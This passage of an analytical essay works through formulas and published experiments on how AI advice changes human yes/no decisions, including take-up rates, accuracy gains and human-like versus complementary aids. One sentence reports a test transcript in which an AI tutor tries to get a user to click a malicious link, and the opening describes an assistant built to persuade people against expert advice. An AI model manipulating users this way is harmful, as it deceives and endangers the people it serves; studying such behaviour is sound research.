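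*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) measures whether people follow an AI assistant separately from whether it persuades them. Participants decide whether to approve a budget that experts have recommended, and rate their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talk to an AI assistant that argues that the budget is too high and the experts' risk estimates are exaggerated, and answer both questions again. A switch to rejecting the budget counts as following the assistant, and a change in the rating counts as persuasion. A participant whose rating falls from 80 to 55 but who still approves the budget has been persuaded to some extent, which counting only switches would miss.

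In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people's confidence in themselves rose more over the task if they had seen AI advice. But they rated their confidence only before and after the whole task, so the study can't link the rise to any single decision.

The other effect is that advice can make different people decide more alike or less alike, and overall influence doesn't show which. Suppose ten loan officers judge the same application, the program recommends approval, and two officers switch to approving it. The overall influence is 20 percentage points. If five officers wanted to approve at first, seven now do, and the share of pairs who agree with each other has risen from 44 to 53 percent. If only three wanted to approve at first, five now do, and the share has fallen from 53 to 44 percent.

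In *(De)Noise*, Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues (2024) measured this effect with 643 online participants, who each estimated the prices of the same 30 New York apartments and then reviewed their estimates. People who reviewed them without help changed 29 percent of their estimates, but the changes did not bring the estimates significantly closer to the real prices or to one another. People who saw a statistical model's estimates during the review changed 67 percent of theirs. Their average error fell by about $105,000, and their average distance from the group's mean estimate fell by about $122,000.

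The value of greater consistency depends on the work. An insurance company wants its staff to price the same risk the same way. But people who move toward the same advice also take on its errors, and the model was off by $143,200 on average. If every officer in a bank adopts the same wrong recommendation, a colleague asked for a second opinion won't catch the mistake.

For another group in the experiment, a program picked out pairs of apartments that the participant had ranked differently from how most people would, and asked the participant to look at them again. These participants changed 39 percent of their estimates, and their estimates moved about $26,000 closer to the group's mean and $33,000 closer to the real prices. Overall influence can't be calculated for them, because the program never showed them a recommended price to agree with.

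## How much accuracy the advice adds

An aid can change many decisions without making anyone more accurate. The *accuracy gain* is the share of correct final decisions minus the share of correct initial decisions. A person who is right in 65 of 100 cases before the advice and in 72 afterwards has gained 7 percentage points. On yes/no questions, simple algebra relates this gain to how often people take opposing advice.

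### Where the gain comes from

Suppose a person and an aid judge the same 100 defendants, and the person hasn't yet seen the advice.

| | Aid right | Aid wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 55 | 10 | 65 |
| Person wrong | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

The person and the aid disagree in 30 of 100 cases, so the opposing-advice rate *d* is 0.30. The aid is right in 20 of these cases and the person in the other 10.

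Let *a* be the aid's accuracy (0.75), *h* the person's initial accuracy (0.65) and *q* the share of opposing advice that is correct. Both accuracies include the 55 cases in which the person and the aid are both right, so those cases cancel out when we subtract one accuracy from the other. Only the disagreements remain. The aid alone is right in *dq* of all cases and the person alone in *d*(1 − *q*), which gives

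a − h = dq − d(1 − q) = d(2q − 1)

q = 1/2 + (a − h) / (2d)

In the example, q = 1/2 + 0.10 / 0.60 = 2/3, which matches the 20 correct pieces of opposing advice out of 30. If the aid and the person are equally accurate, the aid is right in half of their disagreements, however many there are. If the aid is more accurate, it is right in more than half, but the share falls toward half as disagreements become more common. With the same two accuracies and 50 disagreements instead of 30, q would be 60 percent.

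The gain also depends on what the person does with the advice. The *good take-up* (*g*) is the share of correct opposing advice that the person adopts, and the *bad take-up* (*b*) is the share of wrong opposing advice that the person adopts. Adopting correct advice fixes a mistake and adopting wrong advice creates one, so if we ignore the rare reversals after confirming advice,

gain = d[q·g − (1 − q)·b]

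Someone who takes half of the good advice and 30 percent of the bad adopts 10 of the 20 correct pieces and 3 of the 10 wrong ones, for a gain of 7 points. Substituting the expression for *q* gives a more informative version:

gain = (a − h)(g + b)/2 + d(g − b)/2

The term (a − h)(g + b)/2 is the aid's lead in accuracy multiplied by the average of the two take-up rates. The person would gain this much by following opposing advice at that average rate, whether or not it was right. Here it is 0.10 × 0.40, or 4 points. The term d(g − b)/2 is the gain from taking good advice more often than bad. It grows with the number of disagreements, since each one is another chance to tell good advice from bad. Here it adds the other 3 points.

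If a person takes good and bad advice equally often, g − b is zero and only the aid's lead matters. The table shows the results for someone who takes 40 percent of opposing advice, good or bad, when the aid contradicts them in either 20 or 50 of 100 cases. As before, the aid's accuracy is 75 percent and the person's is 65 percent.

| | 20 disagreements | 50 disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Correct opposing advice | 15 | 30 |
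| Wrong opposing advice | 5 | 20 |
| Mistakes corrected | 6 | 12 |
| Mistakes made | 2 | 8 |
| Accuracy gain | 4 points | 4 points |

The person changes 20 decisions instead of 8 and is no better off for it. (Real people may of course treat an aid that contradicts them half the time differently from one that does so occasionally.)

An aid can also help someone who is more accurate than it is. Suppose that in 100 cases the aid is right in 55, the person is right in 65, and they disagree in 30. The aid is then right in 10 of the disagreements and wrong in 20. A person who accepts 60 percent of the correct opposing advice and 20 percent of the wrong advice corrects 6 mistakes and adds 4. This standard is demanding, because the person must accept correct advice at more than twice the rate of wrong advice to benefit. Someone who accepts 50 percent of the correct advice and 30 percent of the wrong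 advice corrects 5 mistakes and adds 6.

Reversals change these results only slightly. If the person abandoned 1.5 percent of confirmed decisions, whether right or wrong, the 7-point gain would fall by 0.6 points, because most confirmed decisions were right.

### The ceiling and the floor

The best possible adviser-taker adopts all the good advice and none of the bad, so that g = 1 and b = 0. The worst possible one does the opposite. Putting these values into the formula and adding the person's initial accuracy gives the limits on final accuracy:

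ceiling = (a + h + d) / 2

floor = (a + h − d) / 2

For the 100 defendants, the ceiling is (0.75 + 0.65 + 0.30) / 2 = 85 percent and the floor is 55 percent. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues explain these limits as overlapping areas. The ceiling covers every case in which the person or the aid is right, and the floor covers only the cases in which both are right.

The upper and lower limits on final accuracy differ by *d*, the rate of disagreement, and their midpoint is the average of the two accuracies. If those accuracies stay the same, more disagreement therefore widens the range in both directions. If a person and an aid are each right 70 percent of the time and disagree in 20 percent of cases, the final accuracy must fall between 60 and 80 percent. If they disagree in 50 percent of cases, it can be anywhere from 45 to 95 percent.

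Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also use the ceiling to judge how much of an aid's potential people achieve. They divide the number of correct final decisions by the number of cases in which the person or the aid was right. The person who finishes with 72 correct decisions scores 72 / 85, or 85 percent, but someone who ignored the aid would score 65 / 85, or 76 percent. A more revealing measure compares the gain with the available gain, which is 7 points out of 20.

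### Better than whom?

If a person is right in 65 percent of cases alone and in 72 percent with an aid, the person has improved, but is still less accurate than an aid that is right in 75 percent. Researchers therefore need to say whether they mean better than the person alone, the aid alone, or both.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, call an improvement over the person alone *human augmentation* and an improvement over both the person alone and the AI alone *human–AI synergy*. They argue that augmentation is a sensible standard where law, ethics or safety requires a person to decide. Elsewhere, an organization could use whichever of the two performs better, so the combination is worth using only if it beats both.

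On yes/no questions, a person beats their own initial accuracy if they adopt more good advice than bad, and beats the aid if they reject more bad advice than good. In the example, the person rightly overrules the aid 7 times and wrongly overrules it 10 times, so they finish 3 points behind it. If they still adopted 3 of the 10 wrong pieces of advice but adopted 16 of the 20 correct ones, they would reach 78 percent, beating both the aid and their own initial accuracy.

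With advice, a person can beat the better of the person alone and the aid alone by at most (d − |a − h|) / 2, where d is how often the advice opposes the person's own answer, and a and h are the accuracies of the aid and the person alone. Here that maximum is 10 points. It is zero when the aid's lead, a − h, equals d, because the aid is then right in every disagreement and the person can do no better than follow it.

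Vaccaro and colleagues discuss experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same design for different tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI alone 73 percent, and people with the AI 69 percent. On images of birds, the figures were 81, 73 and 90 percent. Having the AI raised people's accuracy more on the reviews (14 points) than on the birds (9 points), but people with the AI were more accurate than the AI alone only on the birds, by 17 points.

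These averages show little about how people used the advice. Participants would get the hotel result if they took 78 percent of all opposing advice, good or bad, since 0.78 × 18 points is about 14. They would also get it if they took less of the advice but were better at choosing which to take. The bird result is harder to explain without such selection, because people who take good and bad advice equally often become less accurate when the AI is less accurate than they are.

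### What the reviews found

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each result as a standardized effect size (Hedges' *g*), which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. This makes results measured on different scales comparable. Researchers usually consider 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

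People with AI performed better than people alone, with an average effect size of 0.64 (95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). They performed worse than either the person alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, with an effect size of −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07). So in the typical experiment, the AI helped people, but using only the better of the two would have worked better.

The averages hide large differences between the experiments:

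| Experiments | Effect compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| People alone better than AI alone | +0.46 |
| AI alone better than people alone | −0.54 |
| Tasks with a choice among set options | −0.27 |
| Tasks in which people create something | +0.19 |

The result for creative tasks comes from only 34 effect sizes and is not significantly different from zero, but it is significantly different from the result for decisions. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

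Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are more accurate than an AI are also better at knowing when to overrule it. That may be true, but the same pattern of gains and losses can appear without any difference in judgment. Suppose a person disagrees with an aid in 30 of 100 cases and takes half of the good advice and 20 percent of the bad. If the aid is right in 75 cases and the person in 65, the person finishes with 73, two points below the aid. If the person is right in 75 and the aid in 65, the person finishes with 76, one point above their own initial score. A person who keeps most of their initial decisions misses more chances to correct errors when those decisions are less accurate than the aid's. In more than 95 percent of the systems in the review, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so this probably explains some of the pattern.

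The averages are also open to doubt. Smaller studies tended to report larger improvements over people alone, which may mean that studies without an improvement were less likely to be published. Vaccaro and colleagues found no such sign for the comparison with the better of the person or the machine alone. But that comparison is less stable over time. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, notes that their review found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023.

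Most of the AI in that review was not generative. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same researchers, describes a self-updating review in which AI agents find peer-reviewed experiments with generative AI and extract the numbers. As of October 26, 2026, the review contained 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (an effect size of 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (−0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 effect sizes in 54 experiments, because most studies didn't measure the AI alone. It shrinks to −0.20 without eight experiments that the researchers flagged as outliers.

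Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern, at least in published experiments. But many of these experiments involve writing or other open-ended work, so they don't measure how advice affects a yes/no decision. The automated method also needs more checking. The researchers reviewed only 30 papers at each stage themselves, and a second AI agent agreed with the decision to include or exclude a paper 83 percent of the time.

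Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, offer a more hopeful reading of the 2024 review. They found that only 10 of its 74 papers included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. Without this feedback, people have little chance to learn when the AI is reliable, and so to take up its good advice more often than its bad advice.

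Among experiments in which the AI explained its advice, the effect compared with the better of the person or the AI alone was 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. The 0.30 estimate comes from only 24 effect sizes, and its 95 percent interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies gave feedback to only some of their participants, so other differences between the experiments could explain the result. Berger and colleagues acknowledge this and call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

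### When the AI is right and when it is wrong

An average gain combines cases where the advice can help with cases where it can do harm, so separating them is useful. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) did so in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, using a much wider range of questions than most studies of advice use. Their 1,886 questions came from nine existing sets and covered obscure facts, graduate-level science, long stories, and whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously.

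On the 952 questions in the main comparison, GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI language model, was right 68.9 percent of the time, and individual participants were right 43.5 percent. The model was wrong and a majority of participants were right on only 8.9 percent of questions, so even a perfect method of choosing between the two answers could have reached only about 78 percent. A method that chose based on each side's confidence reached 69.3 percent, or about four more correct answers than the model alone.

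Xu and colleagues then gave new participants the questions on which the model was least confident, along with its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. The table shows how often individual participants were right on the 122 questions in the final test.

| | Without suggestions | With suggestions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 points |
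| Model wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 points |
| All 122 questions | 28.4% | 38.3% | +9.9 points |

The model alone was right 37.7 percent of the time, so people with suggestions scored nominally higher than both baselines. Their lead over the model was about two answers out of 366.

Accuracy rose on questions the model got wrong, but the increase was not statistically significant. Wrong advice on a yes/no question can only lower accuracy or leave it unchanged, but these questions usually had more than two possible answers. The model's second suggestion could be correct when its first was not, and participants could recognize that a suggestion was nearly right and correct it.

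Xu and colleagues take the lack of a significant gain on these questions as a sign that people relied too much on the model. That inference is doubtful, because someone who judged wrong advice perfectly might gain nothing from it either. Overreliance should make people less accurate. Their other evidence is better. Participants adopted the model's suggestion 77 percent of the time when it was right and 61 percent of the time when it was wrong. On 15 questions, most people were right without help, but most of those who saw two wrong suggestions answered incorrectly. But on 18 others, most were right despite two wrong suggestions.

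Participants gave no answer before seeing the suggestions, so the 77 and 61 percent don't measure good and bad take-up. The comparison group could also get help, since Xu and colleagues allowed participants to search the internet and use other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on AI exclusively.

Another form of help fared worse. The model divided each question into smaller ones, asked participants about those it was unsure of, and assembled the final answer itself. This helped with questions that required several facts in sequence, but the method gave wrong answers to all 17 questions about suspicious behavior. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link. The model divided the question into ten tasks about gardening, the topic of the conversation, and never asked anyone whether the tutor was acting suspiciously.

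### Time and unequal errors

Accuracy gain does not account for the time people spend considering advice. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, point out that advice can improve a decision only when it contradicts the person, and that experts spend considerable time resolving these contradictions. They compare this with having two radiologists read each scan, which improves accuracy but has not become common in the United States because of its cost.

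Their approach subtracts the cost of dealing with advice from the value of better decisions. In its simplest form, if one more correct decision is worth *v* and one piece of opposing advice costs *c* to consider,

value = v × gain − c × d

The time people spend considering advice depends on *d* whether or not they adopt it, so advice they usually reject takes a lot of time for what it achieves. Suppose a doctor needs three minutes to consider each disagreement. In the example with 30 disagreements and a gain of 7 points, the doctor spends 90 minutes per 100 cases, or about 13 minutes for each additional correct decision. For the person who takes good and bad advice equally often, the gain was 4 points with either 20 or 50 disagreements. Each additional correct decision takes 15 minutes with 20 disagreements and almost 38 with 50.

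Wolczynski and colleagues propose aids that withhold advice when its expected benefit doesn't justify the effort of considering it. Their system estimates where a particular expert tends to be wrong and how likely that expert is to accept advice that contradicts their judgment. It may give up some accuracy on cases the expert handles well to gain accuracy on cases the expert handles poorly, so a less accurate program can be the better adviser. They tested the system on real data sets but with simulated experts, and practicing experts may respond differently to an aid that sometimes gives no advice.

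Accuracy gain also gives every error the same weight. Suppose advice leads a doctor to correct 10 mistakes and make 3 new ones among 100 patients, which raises her accuracy by 7 points. The 10 were healthy patients she had first diagnosed as ill, and the 3 are ill patients she now sends home. If missing an illness is five times as bad as a false alarm, she has avoided 10 units of harm and caused 15.

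Vaccaro and colleagues recommend measures that include the expected harm from different errors, as well as time and money. They note that keeping a person involved can make sense even when an AI is cheaper and more accurate on average, if the person prevents some of the rare errors that do the most damage. If a study reports the gain separately for ill and healthy patients, readers can decide how much weight to give each group.

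## Why a less persuasive aid can change more decisions

Apart from the rare reversals, an aid can change a yes/no decision only when it contradicts the person. An aid that seldom does so can change few decisions, however convincing it is, while one that contradicts people in most cases can change many, even if they reject most of its advice.

The rates *d*, *s* and *r* make this exact. Switches to the advice make up a share d × s of all cases, and switches away from it a share (1 − d) × r. Overall influence is the difference between the two:

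overall influence = d·s − (1 − d)·r

For the 100 invented cases that introduced these rates, the formula gives 0.10 − 0.03, the same 7 points as counting the cases.

The formula only rearranges counts, so it holds for any set of yes/no decisions. An experiment can show which values of *d* and *s* occur together in practice.

If *r* is zero, aid B changes more decisions than aid A whenever

d_B / d_A > s_A / s_B

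The less persuasive aid changes more decisions if its take-up rate is lower by a smaller factor than its opposing-advice rate is higher. For example, an aid that contradicts people twice as often as another changes more decisions if people take its opposing advice more than half as often. In the earlier example, B contradicted the person 2.5 times as often as A, and A's take-up rate was 50 percent. B would therefore have changed more decisions than A at any take-up rate above 20 percent, and its actual rate was 30 percent.

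Overall influence can't exceed *d*, so an aid that contradicts people in 10 percent of cases can change at most 10 percent of their decisions, however persuasive it is. An aid that contradicts them in half of all cases will change more decisions than that once its take-up rate exceeds 20 percent.

### Equally accurate aids can disagree with people at very different rates

An aid can contradict people more often without being much better or much worse than they are, because *d* also depends on which cases each side gets wrong. Suppose a person is right in 63 of 100 cases and an aid in 75. If the aid errs only where the person errs too, they disagree in 12 cases. If their errors never coincide, they disagree in 62. If the aid's errors are unrelated to the person's, they should disagree in about 0.75 × 0.37 + 0.25 × 0.63, or 44 percent, of cases.

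In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) ask when a person with an AI does better than either alone, taking unrelated errors as the baseline. Their "Agreement" condition requires the final decision to be the shared answer whenever the person and the AI already agree, which is the same as setting *r* to zero. They analyzed seven clinical studies and found that the combination could still do better than either alone when clinicians accepted some wrong advice too readily, provided the clinicians and the AI tended to err on different cases.

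### An experiment with 18 aids

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues wanted to separate the effect of *which* cases an aid gets wrong from the effect of *how many*, so they needed aids that were equally accurate but wrong on different cases. They first had 305 people make yes/no predictions without help, to find out which cases people get wrong. There were three tasks of 50 cases each: whether a defendant would be arrested again, how a speed date had turned out, and a question about someone's age. People were right 59 percent of the time on both the defendants and the dates, and 72 percent on the ages. Every task had some cases that most people got wrong and others that almost everyone got right.

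The researchers then made up the advice themselves, choosing in advance which cases each aid would get wrong. The human-like aid erred only on cases that people also got wrong. The complementary aid, which the researchers call "anti human-like," erred only where most people were right. A third aid erred at random. The researchers made each kind of aid for three tasks at two levels of accuracy, for a total of 18 aids. Within a task and level, the three kinds were equally accurate.

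Another 596 people, recruited on the online platform Prolific, took part in the test. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one aid. For each of the 50 cases, participants made an initial decision, saw the advice and made a final decision. They got feedback after every case in the first 25. In the other 25 they got no feedback but could earn a bonus for good performance. After each half, they rated the aid before learning how accurate they and the aid had been.

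The rates follow from how the decisions divide among the four paths through an advised case.

| | Human-like aid | Random-error aid | Complementary aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing-advice rate (*d*) | 25.6% | 44.3% | 56.8% |
| Take-up rate (*s*) | 43% | 31% | 26% |
| Reversal rate (*r*) | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| Switches to the advice, per 100 cases | 11.1 | 13.7 | 15.0 |
| Switches away from it, per 100 cases | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
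| Overall influence | 9.9 points | 12.8 points | 14.4 points |

(In the text of the paper, the take-up rates appear as "0.43% vs 0.26%". These are proportions, so they mean 43 and 26 percent.)

The random-error aid contradicted people in 44.3 percent of cases, almost exactly the rate expected if its errors were unrelated to theirs. The complementary aid contradicted people 2.2 times as often as the human-like aid, while its take-up rate was lower by a factor of only 1.6, so it changed more decisions overall.

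The human-like aid would have had the larger effect if participants had taken the complementary aid's opposing advice less than about 19 percent of the time. To match the human-like aid's 9.9 points, the complementary aid needed 10.5 switches to its advice per 100 cases, because 0.6 switches went the other way. That is 18.5 percent of its 56.8 disagreements (19.5 percent if reversals are ignored for both aids). The human-like aid's take-up rate would have had to change much more to reverse the result. With only 25.6 disagreements per 100 cases, it needed a rate of 61 percent to match the complementary aid.

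The differences between the human-like and complementary aids in overall influence (p < 0.001) and take-up were both highly significant. The random-error aid had significantly higher overall influence than the human-like aid and a significantly lower take-up rate, but it did not differ significantly from the complementary aid on either measure. So the clear contrast is between an aid that shares people's errors and aids that don't.

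These results held when the researchers controlled for the task, the aid's accuracy and the half of the experiment, each of which also had an effect. Participants took opposing advice about 18 percentage points more often from the more accurate aids, and about 7 points more often in the second half. The researchers can't say whether the bonus, the lack of feedback or practice caused the increase in the second half, because all three coincided.

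### Did the extra changes help?

The researchers hadn't set out to test accuracy, and they present these results as exploratory. Participants in the three groups were about equally accurate before they saw any advice. Afterwards, those with the complementary aid were slightly more accurate and had improved slightly more, though both differences were only just significant (p < 0.05). The human-like aid added more accuracy per disagreement, though this difference was also only just significant.

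The approximate gains below come from applying the accuracy formula in the previous section to the published tables. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues do not report these figures themselves.

One of their regressions separates correct from wrong advice, and its coefficients give the good take-up *g* and the bad take-up *b* for each aid. For the human-like aid they are 0.47 and 0.34. The overall take-up rate of 0.43 is an average of these two, weighted by how much of the opposing advice was correct, so about 75 percent of it must have been correct. The aid's lead over the participants, d(2q − 1), is then about 0.13. The same steps give 0.12 for both the random-error aid and the complementary one. The three figures should match because the aids were equally accurate, and they nearly do. The table uses a lead of 0.12 for all three.

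| Per 100 cases | Human-like aid | Random-error aid | Complementary aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct opposing advice | 19 | 28 | 34 |
| Wrong opposing advice | 7 | 16 | 22 |
| Good take-up (*g*) | 47% | 37% | 36% |
| Bad take-up (*b*) | 34% | 21% | 12% |
| Mistakes corrected | 8.8 | 10.3 | 12.3 |
| Mistakes made | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| Accuracy gain | 6.5 points | 6.9 points | 9.5 points |

Reversals would lower each gain by about half a point, to roughly 6 points for the human-like aid and 9 for the complementary one.

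This fits the paper's charts, which show the complementary aid slightly ahead. The gain per disagreement is about 25 points for the human-like aid and 17 for the complementary aid, and the charts rank them the same way. Participants with the human-like aid also came significantly closer to the ceiling on their accuracy. In the reconstruction they reach about 84 percent of it, against 74 percent with the complementary aid. The complementary aid's ceiling is much higher because it errs only where most people are right, so it and the typical person are almost never wrong on the same case.

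Grgić-Hlača and colleagues argue that the aid that changed more decisions also improved more of them because the aids gave more good advice than bad and participants took the good advice more often. But changing more decisions doesn't automatically mean improving more of them. If participants had taken each aid's good and bad advice equally often, at the take-up rate they actually showed for that aid, the gain would have been the aid's lead times that rate, or 5.2 points for the human-like aid and 3.2 for the complementary one. The complementary aid would then have helped less, despite changing more decisions. It actually helped more because participants rejected nearly nine in ten of its wrong recommendations.

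*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* reports an experiment with general knowledge questions in which advice had much more influence but produced no significant gain in accuracy. The 410 participants were right 62.7 percent of the time at first. The advice contradicted them in 38.6 percent of trials, and they switched in 58.3 percent of those. If we ignore reversals, the overall influence was 22.5 points, well above that of any of the three aids. Yet the participants' final accuracy was only 63.1 percent. The advice came from earlier participants' answers, so at 62.5 percent it was no more accurate than the people receiving it. By the accuracy formula, the recipients' good take-up was less than 3 percentage points above their bad take-up.

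### What participants thought of the aids

After each half, participants rated how useful and how predictable the aid was on a scale from −2 to 2, and estimated how many of its answers had been correct. These are the average ratings.

| | Human-like aid | Random-error aid | Complementary aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Estimated accuracy | 74% | 72% | 68% |
| Predictability | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.01 |

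Participants rated the complementary aid significantly below the other two on all three questions. Yet it was exactly as accurate as they were, and it was probably the most useful if usefulness means improving people's decisions.

The feedback may explain some of this. By the reconstruction above, it showed participants that the complementary aid was wrong where they had been right about 22 times in 100, compared with about 7 times in 100 for the human-like aid. People notice such an error because they know the answer, and they might well remember it better than the cases in which the aid saved them from a mistake. The predictability ratings are easier to explain, since the human-like aid gave the participant's own answer three times out of four.

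Grgić-Hlača and colleagues suggest that the ratings may explain the take-up rates: people are readier to take opposing advice from an aid that seems accurate, useful and predictable. The random-error aid fits this account poorly. Participants rated it about as useful and accurate as the human-like aid, but took its opposing advice 12 percentage points less often. Only the predictability ratings separate the two aids, so predictability would have to explain the gap largely on its own. The complementary aid had clearly worse ratings than the random-error aid, but its take-up rate was not significantly lower.

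### The aids contradicted people on different cases

A simpler explanation for the complementary aid's low take-up rate is that it may have contradicted people when they were hardest to persuade. Random assignment made the three groups of participants alike, but their disagreements with the advice could still differ, because the aid determines who gets contradicted and on what.

A rough reconstruction shows how much the disagreements differed. People were right in about 63 percent of cases without help, so the aids must have been right in about 75 percent. If the human-like aid and the complementary aid each get 25 of 100 cases wrong, and never the same case, the counts of correct and wrong opposing advice above determine the rest.

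| Cases | Number | Human-like aid contradicts | Complementary aid contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both aids right | 50 | 16 wrong decisions | the same 16 wrong decisions |
| Only the complementary aid right | 25 | 7 right decisions | 18 wrong decisions |
| Only the human-like aid right | 25 | 3 wrong decisions | 22 right decisions |

The researchers built the aids so that, when their answers differ, the human-like aid contradicts the minority of people and the complementary aid contradicts the majority. Most of the human-like aid's opposing advice (16 of 26) comes when both aids give the same answer, compared with less than a third of the complementary aid's.

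People tend to be more confident when they give the majority's answer, whether or not it is right. In the experiments summarized in *Inter-Item Differences in Metacognitive Judgments*, people chose between two answers and rated their confidence. Right answers were given with more confidence on questions that most people got right, and wrong answers were given with more confidence on questions that most people got wrong. *Subjective Confidence in the Response to Personality Questions* reports that this pattern appeared in about 20 tasks, and that a person's confidence predicted whether most others would give the same answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

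Confident people also take less advice. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* describes this as a reliable finding and adds a preregistered test, in which people who were less certain of their initial risk estimates revised them more after an algorithm's advice. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found a similar result, with participants taking opposing advice about 11 percentage points less often on the age task, where people do well without help, than when judging defendants.

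Together, these findings predict that an aid that contradicts the majority will have a low take-up rate, even if people think as well of it as of any other aid. Suppose people never switch to an aid's answer when they feel sure of their own, and switch half the time when they feel unsure, whichever aid is advising them. One aid contradicts them 25 times, and they feel unsure in 22 of those cases. They switch 11 times, a take-up rate of 44 percent. The other aid contradicts them 57 times, and they feel unsure in 30 cases. They switch 15 times, or 26 percent. Both aids are equally persuasive in this invented example, but their take-up rates differ almost exactly as much as in the experiment.

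The objection doesn't affect the 9.9 and 14.4 point figures. They are based on counts of decisions, and because the researchers assigned the aids at random, the difference between the figures is an effect of the aids. The objection does weaken both the description of the complementary aid as less persuasive and the paper's advice to use a human-like aid for especially important decisions, so that people accept the recommendations that matter most. If the human-like aid's take-up rate is high because of the kind of person it contradicts, then switching aids wouldn't make a given doctor more likely to accept a given recommendation.

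### Does an aid pay for its easy mistakes?

Case mix and reputation could both contribute. People may lose faith in an aid that gets an easy case wrong, and then reject its advice on the hard ones. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites a 2006 study by Madhavan and colleagues in which people tended to distrust object detectors that failed on images that looked easy.

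A newer test found a smaller effect of this kind on behavior than its designers had expected. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written instruction. The tool failed once, three times or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams and earn 50 cents for each success. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one failure to 21 cents after five. Bids depended little on which diagrams had failed, averaging 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones (p = 0.16).

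The failures on simple diagrams did, however, significantly more to lower participants' questionnaire ratings of how much they expected AI to help them. This resembles the earlier experiment, in which participants rated the complementary aid clearly below the random-error aid but did not take its advice significantly less often. The two studies are only partly comparable, because participants in the diagram study hadn't made a decision for the tool to contradict, and bidding for a tool is different from giving way to its advice.

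The break-even calculation is still correct if reputation matters, but it becomes harder to use for prediction because *s* then depends on *d*. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) models this dependence mathematically. In the model, a person keeps their own answer when they are confident. Otherwise, they follow the aid with a probability that falls the more often it contradicts them on cases where they are confident. A designer who makes an aid more complementary therefore can't assume that the take-up rate will stay the same. Whether losses in take-up build up over time is a question for experiments on trust.

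### Comparing the aids case by case

Comparing take-up on the cases where both aids are right can separate reputation from case mix. The two aids give identical advice on those cases, and because participants are randomly assigned, those who got a given case wrong should be similar in both groups. Any difference in take-up must then come from the opinions participants have formed of each aid.

The published averages don't show what happened on those cases, and they are compatible with no difference between the aids. Suppose participants took correct advice on the shared cases 47 percent of the time from either aid. That would account for about 7.6 of the 12.3 mistakes that participants corrected per 100 cases with the complementary aid. The other 4.7 would come from the 18 mistakes that the human-like aid also made, so participants would have taken the complementary aid's advice on about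 26 percent of those. That seems quite plausible when most other people make the same mistake.

For datasets without recorded initial decisions, *Beyond AI advice* estimates take-up for each case, then averages these rates within each dataset, separately for correct and wrong advice. This keeps a few cases with many disagreements from dominating the result. But the average still depends on which cases an aid happened to contradict people on. To compare two aids fairly, researchers would have to restrict the average to cases where both give the same advice, or show how take-up varies with the share of people who get each case right without help.

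Even that leaves a gap when two aids give different answers to a yes/no question. People who first answered "yes" disagree with only one of the aids, so nobody can observe how often they would have given way to each aid. This is a particular problem for wrong advice, because in the reconstruction the human-like aid and the complementary aid never give wrong advice on the same case. The random-error aid could help, because it should make some of the same errors as each of the others.

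### Telling good advice from bad

Participants took good advice more often from the human-like aid than from the complementary one (47 percent against 36), but they rejected bad advice less often (66 percent against 88). Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that they see no evidence that similarity helps people distinguish good advice from bad. That's fair for human-like aids, but their regression suggests that dissimilarity does help. The gap between how often people took good advice and how often they took bad advice was about 13 percentage points for the human-like aid, 16 for the random-error aid and 23 for the complementary aid. The complementary aid's gap was significantly wider than the random-error aid's (p < 0.01). The human-like aid's gap was not significantly different from the random-error aid's, and the regression doesn't compare the human-like and complementary aids directly.

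The wider gap raises accuracy, whatever caused it. Its term in the accuracy formula, d(g − b)/2, adds about 6.7 points for the complementary aid and 1.7 for the human-like one. The lead in accuracy adds 2.9 and 4.8 points, respectively. So the human-like aid helped mostly because participants followed it fairly often, while the complementary aid helped mostly because they followed it selectively.

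Participants may not have been any better at recognizing bad advice. By the reconstruction, about nine in ten people answer correctly without help on the cases that the complementary aid gets wrong, so someone who rejects its wrong advice may simply know the answer. Only about a quarter of people answer correctly on the cases that the human-like aid gets wrong, and those few may well be unsure. The case mix could again produce the whole effect, because a person with the same judgment would show a wide gap with the complementary aid and a narrow gap with the human-like aid.

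### From synthetic aids to real ones

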